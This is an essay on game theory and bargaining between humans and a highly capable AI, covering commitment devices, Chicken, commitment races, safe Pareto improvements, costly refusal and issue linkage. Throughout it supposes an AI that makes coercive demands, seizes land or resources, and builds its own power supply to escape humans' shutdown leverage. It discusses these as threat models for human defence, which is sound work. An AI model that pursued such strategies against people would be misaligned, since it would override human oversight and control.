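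## Binding oneself against an opponent who can predict you

Humans could have the means to hurt an AI and still win no concessions from it. If carrying out a threat would hurt them too, the AI may expect them to back down. An AI that understood people well could also tell a real threat from a bluff. This would make bluffing harder, but it would make real threats more effective, because a threat works best on an opponent who can recognise that it is real. In some situations the better predictor therefore ends up with less, though to benefit from this, humans would first need a way to commit themselves to carrying out their threats.

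### Giving up the power to concede

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how to do this in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. He argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this but would accept $16,000. If the buyer just announces a limit of $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe it. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person and will forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in total, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

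The bet works only if the seller knows about it, the buyer cannot get out of it, and the seller has not already made a similar bet on $19,000. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by post, each bound by an offer as soon as they sign it. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, there may be no sale, even though many prices would have suited both.

The third person is another weak point. The seller can offer them a small sum to cancel the bet and point out that they will get nothing if the house sells for $16,000. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that negotiating with all of them would cost too much.

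Institutions can bind people in similar ways. When a legislature fixes its country's position by law and will not meet again before the deadline, foreign negotiators can see that the country's diplomats cannot concede anything more. Armies usually can't make retreat impossible, but for most of history they executed deserters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, this made running away at least as dangerous as staying to fight.

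Schelling concluded that intelligence, wealth and strength are not always advantages in bargaining. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as stubborn as somebody who really is stubborn.

### Playing Chicken with a predictor

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a collision is the worst outcome for both. In the table, the drivers are humans and an AI, and the human payoff comes first. The payoffs are from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

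| | AI swerves | AI drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Humans swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Humans drive straight | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

If humans drive straight, an AI that foresees this will swerve, because it gets 1 by swerving and −9 by driving straight. If it foresees that humans will swerve, it will drive straight and get 5 instead of 3. Humans who know this are choosing between 5 for driving straight and 1 for swerving, so they drive straight.

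The AI doesn't have to predict perfectly. Suppose it always acts on its forecast, and the forecast is right with probability *q*. Driving straight is then worth 14*q* − 9 to humans, and swerving is worth 3 − 2*q*, so driving straight is better whenever *q* is above 0.75. Against an AI that was right only 60 percent of the time, humans would do better to swerve.

The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes a similar game from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A human and an AI that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down, and otherwise neither receives anything. The human reasons that the AI will foresee whatever they write, and writes 9. The AI foresees this and writes 1. The human needs to know that the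 AI predicts well and will choose its best response to what it predicts, but doesn't otherwise need to understand how it works.

### The paradox of omniscience

The political scientist Steven Brams named this problem the paradox of omniscience in the early 1980s, while using game theory to ask how people could tell whether they were dealing with a god. There are 78 distinct games in which two players have two choices each and can rank the four outcomes without ties. *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* finds the paradox in six of them, including Chicken. In these games, an ordinary player who knows that the opponent is omniscient can secure their best outcome and leave the omniscient player with a worse one. In two more games, the ordinary player still does better than the omniscient one, but both would prefer another outcome.

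Brams's solution is to let the players change their choices in turn after the game has started. Suppose humans drive straight and the AI swerves, which gives humans 5 and the AI 1. If the AI then steers back into their path, humans will swerve to avoid −9, leaving them with 1 and the AI with 5. If humans foresee this, they will not try to improve on a compromise in which both swerve. Further moves tend to favour whichever player is stronger or quicker. Brams also found a second paradox, affecting six games, that further moves may not resolve.

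The philosopher Jeff Jordan rejects the solution in *Game theory and omniscience* (2023), arguing that the paradox cannot be resolved in normal games and that omniscience is not the only divine property that can be a handicap in them. Brams and Jordan disagree less than it seems, because Brams avoids the paradox by changing the rules. His extra move lets the AI steer back into the humans' path, but this is safe only if they can still swerve, so it is useless if they have thrown away the steering wheel.

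Greater power can help the AI in other ways. Brams's *Superior Beings* considers three such powers: continuing to move after the other player has to stop, waiting until the other has chosen, and making threats over repeated games. In 31 of the 57 games where the players disagree about the best outcome, none of these powers gives an advantage. This count of possible games is little evidence of how often real disputes resemble them. Brams also assumes that the superior being can't change the payoffs, whereas a capable AI might be able to.

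### Reasons the AI might not swerve

In a game of chicken, humans gain from binding themselves to drive straight only if a collision would be worse for the AI than giving way. If they cannot hurt the AI, it will drive straight too. Humans therefore need leverage before they bind themselves, because binding only makes existing leverage believable.

A threat can deter the AI even if carrying it out would hurt humans more than the AI. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, notes that pedestrians deter trucks by walking in front of them. He also argues that the West stayed out of Hungary in 1956 because the risk of war with the Soviet Union was not worth taking, no matter which side a war would have hurt more.

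The worse a collision would be for the AI, the less sure it needs to be that humans will hold firm before it swerves. Let *c* be the AI's payoff in a collision and *r* the probability it assigns to humans holding firm. With the other payoffs unchanged, the AI will swerve if *r* is above 2/(3 − *c*).

| AI's payoff in a collision | Chance of humans holding firm needed to make it swerve |
|---|---|
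| −9 | 17% |
| −1 | 50% |
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 1 or more | no chance is high enough |

With plenty of leverage, humans can get their way even if they are quite unreliable about holding firm. As the AI becomes more independent and loses less if neither side yields, humans have to be almost certain to hold firm, and eventually the AI won't yield even if they are certain to do so.

It is hard for humans to make a commitment certain. Governments lose elections, and a public that supports shutting down an AI's data centres may change its mind when the hospitals lose power. On the forum post about the number game, one commenter said that a rock on the accelerator would beat any intelligent driver at Chicken. Another replied that the rock has the advantage because it has nothing to lose. People would have a lot to lose, and an AI that predicts them well would foresee their second thoughts.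 It could also look for whoever can release them from their commitment, as the seller did with the third person in the bet.

The AI might commit itself first, perhaps more thoroughly than any government could, by changing its own code. But a commitment can influence only people who know about it and believe it, and humans may be unable to tell what the AI's code will make it do. Schelling noted that one side can benefit from not understanding how the other commits itself, as long as the other side is aware of this. An AI that knew humans could not check its commitment would have little to gain by making it, and would risk a conflict if humans had committed themselves too.

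The AI could also change the game before humans commit themselves. If it expected a threat to its electricity, it could build generators. Another commenter, discussing the game of Chicken against God, concluded that God would refuse to play or change the payoffs.

Or it could adopt a policy of ignoring some of the commitments that people make in order to exploit its predictions. If it drove straight with probability *x* in response to such a commitment, humans would get an average of 5 − 14*x* by committing. They get 3 if both sides swerve, so they would prefer that once *x* is above one seventh. People sometimes turn down unfair offers for much the same reason, even when they lose something by doing so.

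This is probably the AI's best reply, but humans have to know about it before they act. If they have already bound themselves, the policy only adds a one-in-seven chance of a collision. The AI would also have to decide which commitments count as exploitation. A property law written long before the AI existed hardly looks like an attempt to exploit its predictions, but a new law demanding nine tenths of everything would look a lot like one.

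Early language models responded inconsistently to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in preliminary tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in, while others gave in even to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas. The tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of about the same age, so the results are weak evidence of what a far more capable AI would do.

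### Racing to commit

If the first side to commit wins, both sides have a reason to commit before they have thought it through. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, warns that this could end like a game of chicken in which both drivers throw out their steering wheels at once. In one example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to ask for more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other applies a different standard of fairness. When they meet years later, their resolutions force them into a war.

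Being first in this sense depends on what each side knows about the other when it chooses, not on when it acts. An AI that learns of a human commitment before making its own has to take that commitment as given, even if it could have acted much faster than the humans. This could help humans in one respect, because an AI trained on human writing would learn about long-standing laws before it could commit itself to anything.

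Kokotajlo argues that even an AI clever enough to be dangerous might not see the disaster coming in time. It has an incentive to commit early, when it still knows little, so it might make its worst commitments before it is wise enough to avoid them. Kokotajlo thinks commitment races could be a big problem, but is not certain they will be.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AIs, gives a simpler example in an April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs each build a successor that must demand 60 percent of some resource, and each finds out too late that the other has done the same. They could have told their successors to back down if the demands conflicted. But each might fear that the other would see this instruction and demand more.

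In June 2026 the same group published DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which divides such situations into two phases. In the first, each side can restrict how it will later bargain, decide whether to learn about the other's commitments, or spend time preparing. The second phase begins once each side knows the procedure the other has settled on. Both sides then state their demands and what they will do if talks fail. If one insists on 50 percent and the other on 70, there is no deal, and each does what it said it would do in that case.

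A party's bargaining procedure can depend on the other side's. In DiGiovanni's example, one party demands everything if it can prove that the other would eventually accept, and otherwise insists on at least half. An AI following this procedure would take everything from a government that it could prove would give in. If a law prevented the government from accepting less than half, the AI would settle for half. But a law requiring at least 60 percent would lead to a fight.

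A side may also choose not to find out what the other has done. In Chicken, where the ability to predict an opponent can be a handicap, an AI could choose not to predict what humans will do and make sure they knew this. Humans would then have no reason to expect it to swerve. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because the other side might do the same.

The model allows for disastrous mistakes because it does not assume that each side's procedure is the best reply to the other's. But it assumes that every commitment is fully believable and that neither side has private information. Those assumptions are easier to accept for two AIs that can inspect each other's code than for an AI and a parliament.

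### Making a failed bargain less harmful

Some arrangements reduce the harm done when neither side gives way, without settling which side should. Researchers call them safe Pareto improvements, meaning changes to how the parties bargain that leave nobody worse off, and somebody better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used.

Suppose each driver in Chicken is confident that the other will swerve. Each expects to get 5, so neither will agree to a compromise worth 4. Sauerberg and Oesterheld address this by giving the second player another option, conceding outright, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never normally choose it, because swerving always gives that player more. But it gives the two players a total of 8, while driving straight or swerving gives them at most 6.

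The players agree in advance to write down "straight" or "swerve" instead of driving. If the first writes "straight" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes outright and the first pays back 3, leaving the first with 5 and the second with 3. If the answers are reversed, the first pays back 5, and if both write "swerve", the first pays back 4. If both write "straight", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a real collision and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve. The draw is worth −2 to each player on average.

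| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Both straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One straight, one swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so both players have the same reasons as before to go straight or swerve. They can therefore expect to make the same choices as in the original game, and they don't have to agree about who would have won it. If humans could win the original game by committing first, they would still get 5, and the AI would lose less by giving way.

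The arrangement requires payments and binding promises, including a promise by the AI to pay afterward. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, the ability to pay each other made these improvements substantially more common and larger than earlier methods did. An AI and humans with nothing like money to exchange would have fewer such arrangements available.

Another approach keeps the original demands and adds a fallback. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), each party's instructions include a rule for renegotiating if the demands clash. Each party proposes an outcome that is better for both than conflict, and they adopt it if their proposals match. For example, humans and an AI might agree that neither would interfere with the water supply, whatever else they did to each other in a dispute.

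A third method changes what a threat is aimed at. Suppose someone threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the market. Bob could hand the decision to an AI agent that objects to that person burning $100 as strongly as it objects to the advertisements. The person could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and Bob would lose nothing if they did. Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models such a goal, called a surrogate goal, and tested them on 101 threats. Instructing the models to have this goal worked poorly. Additional training worked much better, as did having the model translate each threat into an ordinary one and then respond to the translation without seeing the original.

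All these methods could tempt a party to demand more, since a failed bargain would do it less harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects others to take part only if the methods don't lead to higher demands. A very strong AI might also stay out if failed bargains would hardly hurt it, because it would gain little from making them less harmful. It might not object, though, if doing so had no downside for it.

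### How much a rule should demand

In the earlier example of 100 units, the AI gets 60 and humans get 10 without an agreement, and splitting the surplus equally gives humans 25. If humans could bind themselves to accept no less than 39, the AI would get 61 by agreeing and 60 by refusing, so it would agree. Humans would then get 14 more units than under the equal split because they couldn't accept less.

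Humans could safely demand 39 only if they knew that the AI's payoff without an agreement was 60. If it was 65, the AI would refuse and humans would get 10. A demand for 30, which is what humans had before the AI existed, would work as long as the AI's payoff without an agreement was less than 70. Since humans are likely to know less about the AI's position than it does, they would be wise to demand well below the most they think it would accept.

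The best commitments for humans may therefore be simple rules that people really will enforce. A treaty might require every electricity company to cut off any AI that seized farmland, allow no official to grant exceptions, and require the consent of many countries for repeal. The AI could predict what would trigger the cut-off, and it would have to win over a lot of people to prevent it. Such a rule becomes more effective as the AI gets better at predicting people, whereas a bluff becomes less likely to work because it depends on the AI misjudging them. This treaty would stop working once the AI could generate enough electricity of its own.

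## Refusing bad terms at a cost to oneself

Humans could discourage an AI from making bad offers through costly refusal, which means turning down some of those offers even when they would gain by accepting. Suppose an AI offers a town 5 percent of what the two could produce together, and neither gets anything without a deal. If the town refuses, it loses its 5 percent, but the AI loses the 95 percent it would have kept. An AI that expected the town to refuse would have offered more.

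If humans refuse bad terms, the AI still has whatever it can get alone, so the most it can lose is its share of the surplus from a deal. Carrying out a threat to attack would instead leave the AI worse off than if it had never dealt with humans. Like withholding work in general, refusing has the advantage of giving the AI little reason to disarm anyone.

### How people respond to low offers

Economists have studied refusal mostly with the ultimatum game. An experimenter gives two people $10 to divide. One, the proposer, suggests a split, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. They play only once, so the responder can't hope for a better offer next time. A responder who cared only about money would accept $1, and a proposer who knew this would offer $1.

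People rarely play this way. About 85 percent of proposers offer at least $4, and responders often refuse lower offers. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives the acceptance rates from one paper and the proposer's average earnings from each offer. The last two columns cover responders who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions whose obvious answers are wrong.

| Offer | Responders who accept | Proposer's average gain | Reflective responders who accept | Proposer's average gain from them |
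|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 |

A proposer does best by offering ordinary responders half. The reflective responders accept slightly unfair offers so often that a proposer earns more by offering them $4 than by offering half.

Responders accept $2 far more often when they know the rules stop the proposer from offering more, so getting less than the other player can't be their only reason for refusing. Refusing can discourage low offers only if the proposer is able to make higher ones.

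### Refusing just often enough

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes that a party accept less than its fair share only if the other side also ends up with less than a fair deal would have given it. If both sides instead refused every offer they considered unfair, they would never agree when their ideas of fairness differed even slightly. Accepting every offer would be worse, because an AI that foresaw this would offer almost nothing.

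Suppose there are 10 units to divide and a fair split is 5 each. If the AI asks for 6, humans accept with a probability just under 5/6. The AI then gets slightly less than 5 on average, so it gains nothing by asking for 6. If it asks for 9, they accept with a probability just under 5/9. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a forum post that works through the first of these cases, points out that the rule doesn't wipe out everything the proposer hoped to gain, since an unfair offer could be an honest mistake.

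If the AI keeps asking for 6, humans who follow the rule average about 3.3 instead of the 4 they could get by always accepting. But an AI that knows humans will follow the rule has no reason to ask for more than 5, so they never have to refuse.

Humans might not have to leave anything to chance. In the 2013 version, two parties play four rounds of a game in which full cooperation gives each of them 12 and no cooperation gives each of them 8. One party wants 14 for itself and 9 for the other. The other party should refuse this, but it could accept 11 for the first party and 10 for itself, because both would get less than 12. Similarly, if an AI insisted on 60 percent, humans could agree to do slightly less than five sixths of the joint work. This would be safer than letting one random draw decide the whole deal. It would also prevent the AI from predicting the draw and making low offers only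 when humans were about to accept.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful arrangement, in which each party gets what the other considers its fair share. If humans think 5 each is fair and the AI thinks it should get 6 and humans 4, the AI gets 5 and humans get 4. But the AI would still get 5 if it claimed that humans deserved only 1. A commenter objected that this lets each side hurt the other without losing anything itself. Yudkowsky's rule avoids this problem because the AI loses a little more each time it offers a little less.

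People in laboratory experiments are much harsher than the rule requires. They accept $1 about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent under the rule. Yudkowsky suggests that this could make sense if some other people are soft, meaning that they accept low offers too often. Suppose most responders accept $3 with a probability of 70 percent, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, but soft ones accept it 90 percent of the time, which gives the proposer $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is soft, offering $3 pays better than offering $5, so the others have to refuse more often to make the low offer unprofitable. An AI that dealt separately with thousands of towns and companies would face a similar mixture. If it could tell them apart, it would make low offers only to the soft ones, and the others' willingness to refuse would not protect them.

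An AI could use the same rule against humans who had committed themselves to demanding too much. Yudkowsky gives the example of a robot programmed to refuse any offer below $9. He advises offering it $9 no more than 55 percent of the time, so that nobody gains by building such robots.

### When the AI can do without a deal

In these examples, the AI gets nothing if humans refuse. Yudkowsky notes that the rule has to account for the other side's alternatives. Suppose the AI can get 8 of the 10 units without a deal, while humans get 0. The surplus from a deal is then 2, and splitting it equally gives the AI 9 and humans 1. If humans still insisted on 5, the AI would take its 8 without a deal.

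Now suppose the AI makes an offer that would leave it with 9.5. If humans accept with probability *p*, it gets 8 + 1.5*p* on average, which is less than 9 when *p* is below 2/3. Humans therefore have to refuse slightly more than a third of the time to make the offer unprofitable.

Refusal lets humans protect only a share of the surplus, which is what cooperation adds to what the two sides could get alone. Suppose they can produce 10 units together. If the AI would get nothing alone, humans can defend 5 units by refusing bad offers. If it would get 8 alone, they can defend 1, and if it would get 9.5, they can defend 0.25. In each case, if the AI offers humans half of their fair share, they must refuse about a third of the time, even though the share they are defending in the last case is a twentieth of what it was in the first.

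### Why a strike can be believable

Once an AI has made a low offer, humans do better by accepting it than by refusing it, so the AI might doubt that they would refuse. Economists were similarly puzzled by strikes. If a union and a company both know how a strike would end, they could agree to that result at the start and save themselves the cost.

*Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents* (Fernandez and Glazer, 1989; final version 1991) showed that strikes can happen even when both sides are rational and fully informed. In the paper's model, a union and a firm negotiate a new wage contract, and the union decides in each period whether to strike. The model has several equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour that neither side can gain by abandoning. In some of them, the workers strike for several periods before the two sides settle.

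Suppose that under the old contract the workers get 30 a day and the firm gets 70, and that both get nothing during a strike. Everyone expects the firm to raise the workers' pay to 50 after a one-day strike, and to keep it at 30 if they don't strike. A strike would cost the workers 30 and then bring them an extra 20 a day, so they would recover the loss within two days. The firm can see this and will usually agree to 50 at once. If everyone instead expects a strike to achieve nothing, the workers would lose 30 by striking and gain nothing, so they keep working for 30 a day.

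Both sets of expectations are self-fulfilling, which is also how well-informed parties can end up in a long strike. If both sides expect to settle on the tenth day, neither gains by ending the strike early, because workers who go back on the third day look like people who will accept 30, and a firm that tries to settle that day encourages them to hold out for more.

Humans could therefore credibly refuse an AI's terms without being irrational or binding themselves in advance. But a public that had accepted every offer for twenty years might be in the position of the workers at 30, even if its work was as valuable as ever. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* traces models of this kind back to Nash's 1953 theory of threats.

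### A reputation for obstinacy

People can also make refusal credible by seeming unreasonable. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models a negotiation in which each bargainer has a small chance of being truly obstinate, which means always demanding a fixed share and refusing anything less. Ordinary bargainers then have a reason to imitate the obstinate ones. Each side makes its demand and waits for the other to give in.

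Suppose humans and an AI each demand 60 percent of a surplus, and each day of delay reduces whatever a side eventually gets by 1 percent. A side that gives in gets 40 percent of the surplus. If it waits another day, it loses 0.4 percentage points but gains 20 if the other side gives in first. Waiting therefore breaks even if there is a 2 percent chance each day that the other side will give in, and in equilibrium both sides give in at that rate. The longer a side holds out, the more likely it is to be truly obstinate.

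The starting reputations now decide who is stronger. Suppose humans have a 10 percent chance of being obstinate and the AI has a 1 percent chance. At these rates, humans would have to hold out for 115 days before the AI could be certain they were obstinate, while the AI would have to hold out for 230 days to convince humans of the same. An ordinary AI would not hold out against humans it knew would never yield, so it does better to give in early. In equilibrium, the AI gives in immediately with 90 percent probability. If it doesn't, the chance that it is obstinate rises to 10 percent, and the two sides are evenly matched.

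Patience can reverse this result. If the AI loses only 0.1 percent a day from delay, humans give in immediately with a probability of about 84 percent, despite their stronger reputation. If both sides are almost certainly ordinary and have many possible demands to imitate, their shares become inversely proportional to their impatience. An AI that is ten times as patient as humans then gets ten elevenths of the surplus, the same share as in Rubinstein's bargaining model, where nobody is obstinate.

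*Bargaining and reputation*, by Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, reports laboratory experiments based on this model in which subjects did imitate obstinate bargainers. An AI that read people well might recognize the imitation. Humans would then benefit only from the people and institutions that really would refuse bad terms.

Quite a lot of people may be willing to refuse bad terms at a cost to themselves. In the ultimatum experiment, four out of five people turned down $1. *Coercion and Provocation* used survey experiments and found strong evidence that threats can make their targets more determined, with weaker evidence that the reasons are honour, vengeance and concern for reputation. But the people who turned down $1 lost only a dollar, and they might still accept bad terms from an AI that runs the hospitals, because refusing could lead to deaths.

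### Why giving in once can be expensive

Strong states often fail to get what they demand from weak ones. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) covers 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The target complied fully in 41 percent of them.

| State making the threat | Threats | Target complied fully |
|---|---|---|
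| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Did not spend more | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target did not | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |

A strong state may demand more, or threaten states that are especially unlikely to yield, so these figures do not show that strength is a handicap. Downes and Glaser (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that both sides of the debate over nuclear threats have neglected this kind of selection. A threat can also fail even though the state that made it goes on to get what it wanted. Iraq ignored the American demand to leave Kuwait in 1990, and the United States and its allies then drove its army out. Sechser counts this as a failed threat, and also counts partial compliance as failure.

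*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) argues that strong states' threats can fail because giving in would hurt the target's reputation. A state that gives in once may face further demands, so even a fairly small demand can be worth resisting. The stronger state could make up for this by demanding less or paying compensation, but strong states tend to underestimate how much their targets would lose by giving in.

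*A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, a later paper by Sechser, models how yielding invites further demands. Suppose a strong state demands part of something worth 100. If the weaker state refuses, they fight over it, each with an even chance of winning. Whatever the outcome, the strong state loses 10 by fighting, while the weaker state loses 10 if it is tough and 30 if it is soft. The strong state doesn't know which type it faces. A tough state expects 40 from war, so it will give up at most 60. A soft state expects 20, so in a single dispute it will give up as much as 80.

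Now suppose a second dispute of the same kind will follow, and both sides value it half as much as the first. If a soft state gives in to a demand that a tough one would have refused, it reveals that it is soft, and the strong state will demand 80 next time. If it fights, the strong state will think it is tough and demand only 60. That difference of 20 is worth 10 to the soft state, because the second dispute matters half as much. It will therefore fight rather than give up more than 70 in the first dispute, though it would have given up as much as 80 if no second dispute were coming.

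A stronger coercer takes more risks. With these losses from war, the strong state will make a demand that only a soft target accepts as long as the chance of facing a tough one is below 50 percent. If the strong state would lose 5 from war instead of 10, and each kind of target would lose one and a half times as much as before, the limit rises to 60 percent. The strong state then fails more often but gains more on average. By this reasoning, an AI that lost little from a refusal would often make demands that humans might refuse.

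A far more capable AI could reduce humans' resistance by convincingly promising not to demand more later. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that coercion requires such assurances as well as credible threats, though very strong parties find the assurances hard to make convincing.

A far more capable AI might also escape Goliath's curse by knowing more about what humans will accept. In Sechser's model, a coercer that knows exactly what the target will accept demands exactly that, and the two never fight. A soft target would then give up 80 each time, and could not convince the coercer that it was tough by fighting. Tough humans would still do better than soft ones, because the AI would know it had to demand less of them.

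### Finland and the Soviet Union, 1939

Sechser's main example is Finland. In the autumn of 1939, Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad from a possible German attack, so the Soviet Union demanded a naval base at Hanko, a new border on the Karelian isthmus, anchorage rights in Finnish ports and several islands in the Gulf of Finland. It tried persuasion first and then threatened war. Its negotiators spent months trying to find out how much Finland would concede, at one point repeatedly pointing at a map and asking, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns recognized the tactic and refused to cooperate. Finland made counteroffers and Stalin softened some demands, but the two sides did not reach a deal.

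The Soviet army attacked on 30 November. According to *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* (Sechser, 2022), Stalin now also aimed to replace Finland's government with a puppet Communist regime. Western democracies expressed support for Finland but sent no troops. The Finns fought for more than three months before asking for peace. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and the Finnish army destroyed thousands of Soviet aircraft and tanks.

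Finland had to give up more territory than the Soviet Union had first demanded. But it kept its independence and democracy while other countries in eastern Europe fell under Soviet control, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of Kimmo Rentola's *How Finland Survived Stalin* points out. The danger continued after the peace, and History Today's *‘How Finland Survived Stalin’ by Kimmo Rentola review* mentions plans in the late 1940s for a coup that would have installed a communist government.

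If Stalin would have stopped at his original demands, Finland made a terrible mistake by refusing them. The best argument that he would not have stopped comes from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. They also faced Soviet threats in 1939, but they accepted Soviet bases, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following year. The comparison is suggestive, but nobody can know what Stalin would have done if Finland had given in. Sechser concludes that each side overplayed its hand.

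Melos also refused a much stronger power, but its refusal only forced Athens into a siege that it could easily sustain. The Soviet Union lost soldiers and equipment fighting Finland while it was preparing for a much larger war, and continuing the fight risked bringing in Britain, France or the United States. Finland also asked for terms while its army was still fighting, so the Soviet Union could avoid further losses by agreeing to them. By the time Melos surrendered, Athens had nothing more to gain from a compromise.

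### When the AI doesn't need a yes

Refusing bad terms, even at a cost to oneself, protects only what the other side cannot get without cooperation. Finland rejected the Soviet demands, but its army also fought. If it hadn't, the Soviet Union could have taken the islands without a fight. Similarly, an AI may need people's cooperation to get its cooling pumps repaired, but it may be able to occupy a field without anyone's agreement.

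An AI that had learned that humans refuse most demands might stop making them and take what it could. Sechser's data are little help in judging this danger, because they exclude cases in which a state seized something first and made its demand afterwards. In 1996, for example, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on the same small island and warning each other to drop their claims. The failure rate of threats therefore does not measure how often strong states get what they want.

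The AI could also replace the people who refuse. *Wage Bargaining with Time Varying Threats* describes how a firm can prepare for a strike by stockpiling a month's goods, arranging help from competitors or planning to hire other workers. A union can prepare too, by arranging strike pay. An AI could gain from such preparations even if it never used them. In the example with 10 units, an AI that raised what it could get alone from 8 to 9.5 would increase its share under an equal split from 9 to 9.75, so it would be willing to spend up to 0.75 on machines that might never do any work. The AI would also learn from each refusal which jobs it still needed people for, and other people might take those jobs unless many people refused.

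The AI might wait, correctly expecting humans to give in once the hospitals lost power. Humans could change that expectation by practising refusal in disputes they could safely lose. A city that had twice gone a month without AI-run buses rather than accept bad terms would have shown how long it could hold out.

Humans would not need to refuse every disappointing offer. In Sechser's model, a state that accepts a modest demand does not damage its reputation, because a tough state would have accepted it too. Humans could likewise accept modest demands and refuse only those that a weak party alone would accept.

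## Linking one issue to another

An AI that can occupy a field without help loses nothing if the owners refuse to sell it. But the owners' government may control something else the AI wants, such as the power line to its data centre, and could use issue linkage, which means offering to settle the two matters together.

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, explained issue linkage with the economics of exchange. Two governments may each want a concession that the other has no reason to make. Talks on either subject alone would fail, but a swap could leave both better off. The negotiation scholar James Sebenius developed the idea in 1983, treating the choice of which issues to discuss as a bargaining move. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*,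 note that these early works also stressed that joint talks cost more to conduct.

### A swap and a threat

Suppose the stronger side controls issue A and the weaker side controls issue B.

| | Worth to the stronger side | Worth to the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| Issue A (the stronger side controls it) | 4 | 10 |
| Issue B (the weaker side controls it) | 9 | 2 |

If each side keeps what it has, the stronger gets 4 and the weaker gets 2. If they swap, the stronger gets 9 and the weaker gets 10. The weaker side gains 8 and the stronger side only 5, however large the difference in their overall strength. If they could also exchange money, splitting the total gain equally would give each side 6.5, so the weaker side would pay the stronger 1.5 on top of the swap.

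Now suppose B becomes less useful to the stronger side. When B's value to it has fallen from 9 to 5, the stronger side gains only 1 from the swap, but the weaker side still gains 8 and may not notice that anything has changed. Once B is worth less than 4 to the stronger side, that side does better by keeping A, and the exchange ends. The weaker side could still save the exchange by adding something to its offer. If B were worth 3 to the stronger side, anything worth more than 1 to that side would be enough, and the weaker side would be willing to give up as much as 8.

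Tollison and Willett observe that in most of the well-known attempts at linkage, a country that dominated one issue was trying to use its power there to get its way on others. Suppose the weaker side has let the stronger side use B freely for years, so the stronger side has 13 and the weaker side has nothing. The weaker side then threatens to take B back unless it gets A. The weaker side would gain 2 by taking B back and the stronger side would lose 9, so the threat is believable, and the stronger side hands over A.

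The two sides end up with 9 and 10, as in the swap. But the stronger side has lost 4 from where it started, whereas in the swap it gained 5. It will probably call this blackmail and look for a substitute for B.

### Evidence from alliance negotiations

Examples of linkage that worked are easy to find, because successful negotiations leave treaties behind and failed ones often leave very little. For *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) searched diplomatic histories for failed military alliance talks and combined them with a database of signed alliances. The collection covers 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European power. Of these, 181 produced an alliance and 127 did not.

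Poast counted offers of trade cooperation or foreign aid as linkage, because states usually negotiate these separately from alliances. In 1816, for example, Spain asked Britain to help suppress rebellions in its colonies. In return, Britain wanted Spain to open those colonies to trade, but Spain refused.

Poast's study paired negotiations that included a trade offer with ones that did not but were similar in other ways, such as the number of states involved and whether they shared borders. Between 1860 and 1945, a trade offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. Historians may have left out some offers made in talks that failed, which would make linkage look more successful than it was. Allowing for this, Poast puts the effect at no more than 23 points.

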